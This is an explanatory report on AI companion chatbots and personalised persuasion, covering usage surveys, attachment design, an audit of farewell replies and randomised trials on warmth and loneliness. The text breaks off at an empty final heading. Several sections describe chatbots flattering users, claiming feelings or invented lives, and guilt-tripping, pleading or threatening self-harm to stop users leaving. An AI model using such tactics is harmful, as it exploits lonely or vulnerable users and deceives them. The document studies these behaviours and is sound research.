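# AI companions and personalised persuasion: harms to users and how regulators treat them

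## What AI companions and personalised persuasion are

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies sell chatbots for this purpose, but a general assistant such as ChatGPT also counts when someone uses it this way. Personalised persuasion is the use of a chatbot to change what a particular person believes, buys or votes for by adapting the message to them. Both rely on large language models, which learn from a vast body of text how to continue a piece of writing and can therefore converse about almost anything. A companion chatbot can also be used for persuasion, drawing on what a person has confided in it to sell them something or campaign for their vote.

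### Companion apps and general assistants

Replika, which launched in 2017, and Character.AI are among the best-known dedicated companion apps. Users pick or design a character and exchange messages with it, often for months. According to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, published in May 2025, users of some apps pay $10 to $20 a month for more control over the character's looks, traits or voice. Replika charges for certain relationship types, such as partner or spouse, and lets users write a backstory that serves as the character's memories. By May 2025, more than half a billion people had downloaded such products, and the firms said tens of millions used them each month.

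Most companion use seems to happen on general assistants (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot), though companies offer them mainly for information and work. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census, before enrolling them in a trial on attachment. In the previous twelve months, 33% had used AI for company, social contact or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. General assistants accounted for 68% and dedicated companion products for only 5%. The AI Security Institute, the UK government body behind the survey, explains in a chart caption in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that these are shares of the people who reported some companion use, and that they could select several products. Fewer than 2% of all the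 adults surveyed had therefore used a dedicated product.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026), a later survey of 2,000 adults conducted in December 2025, reports a similar pattern. Among regular users of language models, 31% used them for personal and emotional support and a quarter for meaningful conversation, while only a small minority talked with characters on companion apps. A rule that applied only to products marketed as companions would therefore miss most of this use.

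### How many people use them

Estimates for the United States vary widely, mostly because pollsters ask different questions. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, 10% used them for emotional support or advice, and 4% used them for companionship. The margin of error for the full sample was 1.6 percentage points. Among adults under 30, one in five used chatbots for emotional support or advice, double the overall share (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Only 3% of adults used Character.AI, compared with 44% who used ChatGPT.

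A few months later, *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, Elon University, 2026) put the share at 27% of internet-using adults. It counted uses ranging from romantic chat and company when lonely to advice on a friendship and amusement. Someone who plays word games with Gemini could count towards the 27% but would have no reason to tell Pew about companionship. The British figure of 33% is similarly broad because it includes any social interaction with AI over a whole year.

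Estimates for young people vary even more. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that in autumn 2025, 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used chatbots, 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) surveyed people aged 12 to 21 that November and found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. That was up from 13.1% a year earlier and about the same as the 19.8% who had received professional counselling. Almost two thirds of those who had asked a chatbot for help had told nobody about it.

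The newest American survey, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), appeared in October and covers 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. In it, 77% of teenagers and nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or companion, and 47% of teenagers did so at least weekly. These figures include leisure use of every kind, so they are only an upper limit on companion use. Sandle (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support*, reports that nearly 3% of the adolescents in one survey in England had turned to chatbots for mental health support.

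Wording probably explains much of that gap. A 15-year-old in Texas, interviewed for NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be all right. RAND's question covers that conversation, but it is much less clear that the boy would call it mental health support.

### Approval, memory and influence

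Once a chatbot's underlying model can continue text, developers have it write several answers to the same request and ask people which they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns from these judgements to predict how much people would approve of a new answer. The developers then adjust the chatbot over many rounds so that its answers earn higher predicted approval. In this basic form, the method rewards accuracy and kindness only as far as the raters notice them. The raters see one short exchange, but, as Kirk and colleagues point out, people go on to use the product for weeks or years.

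They suggest that this may explain two habits of current chatbots. One is sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's views, actions or self-image whether or not this is warranted. The other is relationship-seeking behaviour, which invites a personal bond by, for example, claiming feelings, describing a supposed private life or expressing investment in the user. Short-term ratings also don't separate liking, the pleasure an activity gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again, which psychologists distinguish. The two usually occur together, but a person can have one without the other, as some gamblers do. Only 11% of the teenage users in the Youth AI Safety Institute's survey enjoyed AI "a lot", which may be a sign of such a gap, though many may simply regard AI as a tool.

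A chatbot can also be optimised for persuasion instead of approval. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes experiments in which researchers used a reward model to predict which reply would be most persuasive, and had the chatbot send that one.

The model keeps no record of a user between conversations, so the software around it stores old messages, or notes drawn from them, and adds the relevant ones to the text the model processes before it replies. This memory makes personalisation possible, which means adapting what a system says to information it holds or infers about one user. The information may be something the user typed, such as an account of a divorce, or a guess based on the user's vocabulary and the hours at which their messages arrive. Microtargeting is personalisation used to persuade. The sender chooses a message to fit a person's demographic, political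 or psychological profile, for example by writing to tenants about rents and to pensioners about pensions. A product can use a stored remark about lonely weekends to ask a kind question on Monday, or to decide when to offer a subscription.

Open persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation influences them through deception, concealment or exploiting a weakness. A chatbot can manipulate people while saying only true things, for example by giving accurate facts about a product but hiding that the manufacturer paid for that selection of facts.

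Some companion app messages are hard to classify as either harmless role-play or manipulation. Claire Boine, a law researcher, told Scientific American that two minutes after she downloaded Replika, the app sent her the message "I miss you. Can I send you a selfie?" People who install Replika have asked for an affectionate character, and they generally know what they are dealing with. Users of another companion app, Soulmate, whom the communication researcher Jaime Banks interviewed after it closed, knew they had not been talking to a person. But the only reason the message gives for returning to the app is a feeling that does not exist, and it works best on people who long to be missed. Many Replika users found such messages unsettling, and some felt guilty for neglecting the character. Such messages are difficult to regulate by wording alone, because the same sentence can be close to harmless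 for a curious academic but close to manipulation for an isolated user.

### How to read the evidence

Most headlines about chatbots and mental health rest on survey associations. For example, *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026), from the mental health charity The Jed Foundation, reports that students who used AI when in emotional distress were more likely to report poor wellbeing and a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, who led the research, told NPR that the data cannot show whether AI use contributes to the distress or distressed students turn to AI. Something else, such as trouble at home, could also cause both. The psychologist Anne Maheux, who was not involved in the research, thinks, based on preliminary data, that the influence may run in both directions. The findings also don't represent American students in general,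 because the foundation collected the data in schools and districts enrolled in its own programmes.

A randomised trial deals with the problem of direction by assigning people to groups at random. The psychologist Rose Guingrich, for instance, had people who had never used a companion try one for three weeks, and compared them with a group who used word-puzzle apps. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured, so a later difference larger than chance would produce must come from the assignment. This applies only to the comparison that the researchers randomised. In a trial of nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users by the MIT Media Lab, heavier use was associated with more loneliness, but participants largely chose how much to chat, so that result is only an association.

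A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. The rise from 13.1% to 19.2% in RAND's survey is 6.1 percentage points, or a relative increase of 47%. Press releases tend to use the larger number. Persuasion studies also use percentage points for ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. If people who talked to a chatbot rate a policy at 55 on average and a control group rates it at 50, the effect is 5 points. That average could result from everyone moving by 5 points or from one person in ten moving by 50, so it does not mean that 5% of people changed their minds.

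Scales for loneliness or depression have no natural unit, so researchers divide by the spread of the scores. The result is a standardised effect size, most commonly Cohen's d:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far individuals typically lie from the average. If two groups average 42 and 40 on a loneliness scale with a standard deviation of 10, d is 2 divided by 10, or 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores are bell-shaped, a d of 0.2 means that the average member of the lonelier group is lonelier than about 58% of the other group. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

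Results for companions are often smaller than that. Kirk and colleagues found that a month of emotional conversations left people 0.06 standard deviations worse off in emotional health than a month of political ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.11. The interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. It matters most when a study finds no effect, because a null result is evidence that any average effect is small only if the interval is narrow. Even a precise average can hide rare but severe harms. A trial of 2,000 people will almost certainly miss a harm that affects one user in 100,000. To study such harms, researchers depend on chat logs, clinical reports and court files, which can show what happened to someone but not how often it happens.

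### The claims in dispute

Critics claim that AI companions distort users' beliefs and relationships. They worry about delusional spirals, long exchanges in which a user grows steadily more confident in a false belief that the chatbot keeps affirming. They also worry about social displacement, in which time with a chatbot replaces time with other people. Lawsuits over the deaths of young users have brought these claims to court. Many users, however, describe companions as a comfort, and a fair assessment has to count that benefit too.

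A related claim is that tailored persuasion can steer people's choices without their noticing. There is an opportunity for this, since some voters consult chatbots about elections. In the AI Security Institute's survey of nearly 2,500 UK voters, 32% of chatbot users had researched election topics with one in the week before the 2024 general election, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. In the United States, 11% of the companion users polled by the Imagining the Digital Future Center had used their chatbot to explore whom or what to vote for. But these people were looking for information, and their asking doesn't show that the answers swayed them. The claim also needs separate evidence that the chatbot changes minds, that tailoring adds to the effect, and that the user fails to notice.

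The last claim is that governments worry about catastrophe at the expense of harms already under way. Near-term harm here means damage to identifiable people from systems now in use, such as a worsened illness, lost savings, a manipulated vote or a death. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death or an irreversible loss of human control. The AI Security Institute studies both, and its report describes loss of control as an uncertain worst case severe enough to justify close attention, a few pages before its findings on emotional dependence. A near-term harm can be just as grave for the people affected, but the two differ in scale and in the kind of evidence available. Near-term harms can be counted from actual cases, while estimates of catastrophic risk rest largely on tests of the abilities that might lead to catastrophe. Government attention can mean laws,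 enforcement, research money or speeches, and a government may well favour catastrophe on one of these measures and companions on another.

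## How companion products build attachment

Attachment to a chatbot usually grows out of repeated, ordinary use, and designers control much of what encourages it. They decide how much feeling the chatbot simulates, what it discloses about its supposed life, what it remembers and how it responds when someone wants to stop. Critics suspect companies of making these choices with revenue in mind. Some evidence supports this, although the economics are more complicated than critics suggest.

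### Availability, simulated feeling and memory

Many people who become attached to a chatbot first use it for a task. Someone might ask ChatGPT to tone down an angry email, complain about the colleague who provoked it and get a sympathetic reply. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) compare this to a friendship at work, which also tends to begin with a shared task. But a chatbot answers at two in the morning, or straight after a quarrel, and the user doesn't have to worry about being judged or becoming a burden.

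Shi and colleagues cite a 28-day trial in which 981 people talked with ChatGPT for five minutes a day. Among participants assigned personal topics, the preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3%, and the preference for discussing them with an AI rose by 11.6%. Neither changed much among those assigned non-personal topics. Nobody had told the model to be supportive, so ordinary personal conversation seems to be enough to start this shift. These were stated preferences, though, and participants may have kept talking to their friends as much as before.

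Companion products also simulate feelings and give the chatbot a life story. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people aged 18 to 26 who were or had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. Six of the 16 had formed the relationship with a general-purpose assistant. One of these relationships began when the chatbot thanked its "human partner" at the end of an essay. The woman asked what that meant, the chatbot asked whether she would be willing, and she agreed.

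People tend to grow closer by gradually revealing more about themselves and seeing whether the other person does the same. A chatbot can always reciprocate because it can make up personal details. When one man complained that his family didn't understand his autism, his AI companion replied that its own family had seemed to hate its autism too. He felt that they could relate to each other and thought the $40 he paid was worth it for his mental health. Another user, lonely on a trip, sent her companion a photo of the place. It recommended a nearby Hunan restaurant where it claimed to have eaten with colleagues on a business trip. She felt less lonely, even though she knew the story was made up.

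Several companions also sent messages expressing needs. When a student mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion replied by asking whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he ended up asking what had caused the worry. Another user spent her mornings assuring her companion that she loved it. Such messages make users feel responsible for the companion, and people find it harder to neglect someone who seems to depend on them.

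Memory appears to build less attachment than one might expect. One interviewee felt that her companion genuinely cared because it brought up small details she had mentioned days earlier. In the UK trial by Kirk and colleagues, half of the participants talked to a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations. They rated its apparent memory at 84 out of 100, against 33 for the version without summaries. Yet they found it no more likeable or engaging, and most other outcomes barely differed. Participants also thought that warmer chatbots remembered more, even when those chatbots had no memory. However, a month of short chats gives a chatbot little to recall, so memory may matter more in a relationship that lasts for years.

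### Answering a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it, especially after a long conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined three sets of conversations and found that between 11% and 23% contained a farewell. A farewell signals that the user is about to leave while the software can still reply.

The researchers tested how six popular apps responded when a user said goodbye. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, pose as a user and exchange four messages with a companion, then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now". They repeated this 200 times per app, and two people coded the replies. Across five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies contained what the researchers classed as emotional manipulation. Some companions complained that the user was leaving too soon or pleaded not to be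 abandoned, others hinted at something worth staying for, and a few described physically holding the user back. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, produced no such replies, which lowers the average across all six to 31.2%.

Responsibility for these replies is harder to assign. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters, and users create many of the characters on such platforms. A character may cling because its creator wanted it to. That explanation fits Replika less well, because it offers a single companion designed by the company. The apps' sources of income don't fully explain the rates either. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertising, but Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps.

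To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then send a goodbye. The software chose one of six replies at random. After a polite farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 further messages. After a reply saying that Jessie wanted "to say one more thing" before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6. Replies with pleading, complaints or a description of grabbing the user's arm kept people for 42 to 63 seconds.

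The promise of one more thing kept people chatting by making them curious, while the cruder replies made them angry enough to answer back. Greater enjoyment did not explain the extra time. The researchers also read the messages of 250 participants who had kept writing after a manipulative reply, and three quarters had repeated that they wanted to go. Many were polite, and one reassured Jessie, after several pleas, that she had been "more than enough". In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. Again, people who received it enjoyed the prospect of continuing no more than those who received a neutral goodbye.

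The result matters mainly because it clearly shows behaviour changing without any gain in pleasure. An extra 82 seconds with an unfamiliar chatbot does little harm, and almost any open question would probably keep people longer than a polite farewell. There is also little reason to expect customers to abandon apps that use the most effective tactic, the promise of one more thing. When another 1,137 people read one of the exchanges, pleading raised their intention to stop using such an app by 24 points out of 100 and physical restraint raised it by 28, but the promise had no such effect. Users who recognise the manipulation may be better able to resist it. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), which summarises the research for a later talk by De Freitas, reports that people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to stay out of curiosity.

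### Ending the relationship

Leaving a companion for good is harder than closing the app for the night. Six of Chen and Hiniker's 16 interviewees had ended their relationship with a companion. One decided to delete the app after an exam because she no longer needed the support, but the farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything". When she logged back in years later to find excerpts for the researchers, the companion wrote that it had missed her. A man who was still in his relationship had tried to give up Kindroid, another companion app, but its moving, talking characters drew him back.

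In the worst case, the companion was a character that another user had based on a mentally ill figure in a novel. It told the interviewee to change her dress before a party and threatened to kill itself when she tried to break up with it. She knew it was not a person, but the threat frightened her, and she is now afraid to try another AI relationship.

The study had sixteen volunteers, some of whom the researchers approached because they had posted publicly about their companions, so it cannot show how common these patterns are. Ten were still in their relationships, and several said they found comfort in them. The companions also behaved inconsistently. When the woman who later deleted her app said she would like to go out and meet people, her companion encouraged her but added that she would always have it in the meantime.

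### Subscriptions, advertising and time spent

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the American consumer group Public Citizen, cites a count of at least 337 revenue-generating companion apps worldwide, which were on course to take more than $120 million together in 2025. Some pricing models directly reward emotional intensity. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees had a fixed number of free messages a day. When her companion quarrelled with her and blocked her, she used them up trying to win it back, and then had to pay for more.

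More time spent on a companion product does not always mean more profit, as Character.AI shows. Its then chief executive said that users spent an average of 80 minutes a day on it, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*, which puts TikTok at 95 minutes and Instagram at 70. 刘 (2026), in *一家AI明星公司申请破产*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives 75 minutes a day and more than 20 million monthly users, but annualised revenue of just over $30 million, or about $1.50 a year for each monthly user. Running the service cost millions of dollars a month, and the company did not seriously push subscriptions and advertising until 2025.

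Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company was still losing large sums even after it made its product worse for users to bring in money. In *An Update on Character.ai* (Character.AI Team, 2026), the company blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. Another reason is that computing costs rise with every conversation, as PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out. A subscriber who pays a flat fee and talks all evening can cost the company more than one who talks for ten minutes.

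The incentive therefore depends on how a company charges. Advertising and message limits give a company reason to increase the time users spend chatting. A flat subscription gives it reason to keep customers from cancelling, however little they use the product, and a user who would feel guilty about leaving is likely to stay. This does not prove that any particular company designed its chatbot to cause guilt, but it means a company could cut the hours people spend with a companion and still profit from their attachment.

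### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

Interviews and app audits cannot isolate the effect of a chatbot's warmth, because people choose their companions. Kirk and colleagues therefore randomised the chatbot's warmth in two trials between April and June 2025, with 3,534 UK adults in total. In the larger trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and, about a month later, answered further questions.

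Everyone used the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which the researchers made more or less relationship-seeking with a steering vector. As a language model processes text, it represents the text at each stage, or layer, as long lists of numbers known as activations. The researchers collected thousands of pairs of replies to the same message, one friendly and personal, the other distant and businesslike. From these they trained a fixed list of numbers, v, that makes the friendly reply more likely when the software adds it to the activations at one layer. They could then set the strength with a multiplier, λ:

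steered activations = original activations + λ × v

The trials used five values of λ, the setting that controlled the chatbot's warmth, from −1 (coldest) through 0 (its usual behaviour) to 1 (warmest) in steps of 0.5. The researchers could have used written instructions such as "be friendly" instead, but users can talk a chatbot out of its instructions. In simulated tests, requests to change manner shifted chatbots with written instructions by about 4 points on a 10-point scale and strongly steered ones by less than 0.25 points.

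Sycophancy also rose steeply as the vector's multiplier increased, so some of the effects below may come from flattery rather than warmth. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional and personal matters or UK policy. The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones in the four-week trial. Scales run from 0 to 100 except in the last two rows.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
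|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (no clear difference) |

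The effects of warmth changed over time. In the first session, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people found the warm chatbots less appealing and partly because they came to like the cold ones more. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of each week's conversations, which the researchers call separation distress, rose by about 2 points a week across all the settings, and faster with warmer chatbots. This is a mild form of the split between liking and wanting. Fading excitement in a human relationship would be no cause for concern if the two people came to understand each other better. But people felt less understood by the chatbots as the month went on, and this decline was faster with the warmer ones.

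Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship were all highest at a warmth setting of λ = 0.5, and people liked the warmest setting less. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the discomfort that almost-human robots can cause.

Commercial chatbots have been moving towards that peak. The researchers gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year, and the median model from 2025 behaved like Llama at a multiplier of about 0.28. The sample doesn't include the current generation of models. Training on first impressions, when warmth has its largest advantage, would be expected to produce this trend even if no developer aimed at attachment.

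Chatbot warmth had no detectable effect on psychosocial health over four weeks, as measured by standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact. For emotional health, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so any average effect, good or bad, is probably too small to matter. Warm chatbots lifted people's mood slightly straight after a conversation, by 2.5 points more than cold ones, but this effect faded over the weeks.

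People who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, but the emotional conversations may not have done harm. Comparison with the single-session trial suggests that the politics group improved while the other group stayed the same. This explanation is tentative because the researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random.

### Number needed to harm

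Kirk and colleagues also grouped participants by whether their individual ratings rose or fell, since averages hide differences between people. For 45%, liking and separation distress both rose, and for 18% both fell. Another 14% liked the chatbot more without growing more attached. The remaining 23% liked it less but were sadder each week to stop, which the researchers call a signal of dependency forming.

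They then borrowed a measure from epidemiology, the number needed to harm. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with exposure − risk without exposure)

For every 23 people who used a warm chatbot for a month instead of a cold one, about one more showed the dependency pattern. That is a difference of 4.3 percentage points, or about 43 people in every 1,000. The reported odds ratio implies a rise from about 21% with cold chatbots to about 25% with warm ones.

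A warm chatbot and emotional rather than political topics each raised the risk by about 4.3 percentage points, or one extra case for every 23 people. Together they raised it by 9.1 points, from roughly 18% to 27%, or one extra case for every 11 people. Adding the two separate effects already gives nearly 9 points, so there is no real sign that warmth and emotional talk amplify each other.

"Harm" is a strong word for this outcome. The classification uses only the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking fell slightly while their sadness rose slightly counts the same as someone who could hardly bear to stop. Separation distress was rising on average anyway, which made people more likely to fit the pattern. The evidence for the first figure of 23 is also fairly weak, with a p-value of 0.025 on a one-sided test, which would be about 0.05 on the more usual two-sided test.

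### Dependence or a mild signal of it

The trial could not have observed severe dependence, in which people keep pursuing something despite damage to their health or livelihood. The researchers scheduled every conversation and paid participants £12 an hour, so nobody had the chance to use the chatbot compulsively or to try to cut down and fail. Much of the rise in separation distress came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Some of it may have been regret that an enjoyable paid study was ending, although that cannot explain why people with warm chatbots were sadder than people with cold ones.

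The trial did include one measure of behaviour. At the end, participants learned that the servers would shut down, and could either finish at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to their chatbot. Of the participants, 44% said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were about twice as high as after a single session. That comparison is not randomised either, and warm chatbots as a group did not receive significantly more goodbyes than cold ones.

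The trial may also understate the problem. Ten minutes a day is a fraction of the time Character.AI's users were spending, and the researchers recruited ordinary adults without regard to loneliness or illness. Even so, Kirk and colleagues suggest that displacement, in which the habit takes up time that could be better spent, may describe their results better than dependency does.

Chat logs from established users point to a similar distinction. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, excluding pure role-play. They define overreliance as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. Behaviour relevant to overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but in only about one in ten of the users' messages. Signs of actual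 harm appeared in 12 conversations (10.5%). Transcripts can miss offline harm, and people who donate their chats may be unusual, but the gap is wide enough to show that relying on a companion often causes no visible harm.

The UK trial shows that warmth can make people want a chatbot more while they enjoy it less, and that this can begin within a month in people who never asked for a companion. The effect was mild, however, and the trial is poor evidence of dependence. Longer studies in which people choose how much to chat are needed to test whether the process continues until someone cannot stop.

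### The case for warmth

Companies answer that people want warmth. Claypool, a critic, collects several versions of this argument. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has presented AI friends as a help to people who feel they have too few friends. Noam Shazeer, a co-founder of Character.AI, said the product could reach "billions of lonely people". A partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that backed Character.AI, wrote that chatbots don't gossip about their users or disappear, so people can speak more freely to them than to a friend. Users have made the same point. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, people who had grown attached to it protested, and the company brought it back for paying customers. OpenAI later let users choose among personalities, including friendly and professional ones.

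The UK trial partly supports this case. People still found the warm chatbots more engaging after twenty sessions, and the warmth did not measurably harm their health. An adult who enjoys a friendly chatbot and stays well has little reason to want protection from it. But people value the warmth less later on than their first few conversations suggest. A protest by attached users is also weak evidence of enjoyment, because people who want a thing more than they enjoy it would protest too.

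The argument is much weaker as a defence of companions that appeal to users not to leave. These appeals kept people in the conversation after most had repeated that they wanted to go, and did not make it more enjoyable. A supportive companion does not need them, since Flourish used none in its replies to 200 farewells.

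## What companion use does to loneliness and time with other people

Loneliness is the distress people feel when they have less connection with others than they want. It is not the same as being alone, so an AI companion could make someone less lonely while they see fewer people, or keep them company without easing their loneliness. Single conversations with a chatbot tend to relieve loneliness. Trials lasting several weeks mostly find that the relief doesn't last. Year-long surveys link heavier use to slightly more loneliness and less time with others, but they cannot establish that chatbot use causes either.

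### Relief after a short conversation

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence of benefit. In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes either chatting with an AI companion, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. A fifth group chatted with the companion presented as a human, and the researchers analysed only the people in that group who believed it. Everyone rated their loneliness from 0 to 100 before and afterwards.

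| Activity | People analysed | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Companion believed to be human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 (no clear change) |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The companion eased loneliness about as much as the human partner did, by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, but this doesn't establish that they are equally good. The groups were small, partly because the researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits for failing a comprehension check, although the results held when they kept these people in. The reported test statistics imply that the companion's true effect could be anything from 7 points smaller than the human's to 6 points larger, a gap as large as the effect itself. The human partner was also a stranger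 doing the same paid task, and a friend might well have done better.

In a longer experiment, people chatted for 15 minutes every day for a week with a companion that ran on GPT-4 and remembered earlier conversations. The 314 people who completed all seven days rated their loneliness at 36.6 on average before a chat and 30.7 after it, and the drop occurred every day. But the relief does not seem to have built up over the week. The published model implies that loneliness before the day's chat fell by about 1.35 points a day, compared with 1.42 points a day among 362 people who only reported how lonely they felt. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may have experienced the daily questions as a form of care.

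The companion's manner made a large difference. In another experiment, with 1,381 people, GPT-4 reduced loneliness by 8.7 points when it acted as a caring companion and by 2.1 when it acted as a formal assistant. A version that could only help with arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar had no clear effect. People rated how heard they felt at 71 out of 100 with the companion, 25 with the assistant and 12 with the limited version. Feeling heard probably explains much of the companion's advantage, but the versions also differed in other ways, including how competent they seemed.

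### Trials lasting two weeks to a month

*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) tested whether daily relief from loneliness leads to less loneliness over time. The trial, at the University of British Columbia, randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another first-semester student, text a chatbot called Sam or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

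UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that students felt less negative after talking to the chatbot, Sam, than after writing in their journal. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students showed less empathy towards Sam than towards a person. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it to feel that they matter.

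A simpler explanation is that the other student could become a friend. In *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, Petrova (2026) reports that a third of the students in the human group exchanged contact details at the end. The pairs had also met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, which may have helped them. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which takes a more favourable view of companions, notes that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier sessions. Most of the students were also not very lonely to begin with. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, warns against concluding that chatbots are harmful and thinks they could still help more isolated people, such as elderly adults.

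These results are compatible with those of De Freitas and colleagues, because a conversation can make someone feel better each time without changing how lonely they are in general. De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness within minutes of a chat, whereas the UBC team compared students' loneliness before the trial and on day 15.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) also found no lasting effect. In this three-week trial, people who spent at least ten minutes a day with a companion ended up no different in loneliness, social health or relationships from people who played word games. The companion users did report a stronger desire to connect with others after one week and after two. That could mean the companion encouraged them to socialise, or that it created a need it could not satisfy.

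The largest of these trials, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for 28 days through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. People assigned personal topics became more inclined to discuss such matters with AI. In the revised version of the paper, the assigned condition had no significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Participants who chose to chat for longer did worse on all four, even after accounting for their starting levels.

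An earlier version of the paper reported small advantages for voice over text after adjusting for how long people chatted. That adjustment can bias the comparison, because the voice itself affected how long people chatted. People with the engaging voice chatted for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. Someone who chats for six minutes by text is probably keener to chat than someone who does so with an engaging voice, so comparing people with equal chatting times partly undoes the randomisation.

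Everyone in the ChatGPT trial used a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one is better or worse than using none. The UK trials by Kirk and colleagues, which found no effect of chatbot warmth on psychosocial health, have the same limitation. Participants in the ChatGPT trial averaged only 5.3 minutes of use a day, far less than many companion users.

One experiment did find a lasting benefit, PsyPost reports. College students who used Replika were less lonely and less socially anxious than a control group one, three and five months later. This is hard to reconcile with the UBC result, since both experiments tested students. Self-reporting cannot explain the difference, because the Replika experiment and the other trials all measured loneliness that way. The difference may depend on the product or on what the control group was doing, and only repeating the experiment with the same comparison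 group would settle it.

### Two weeks without AI

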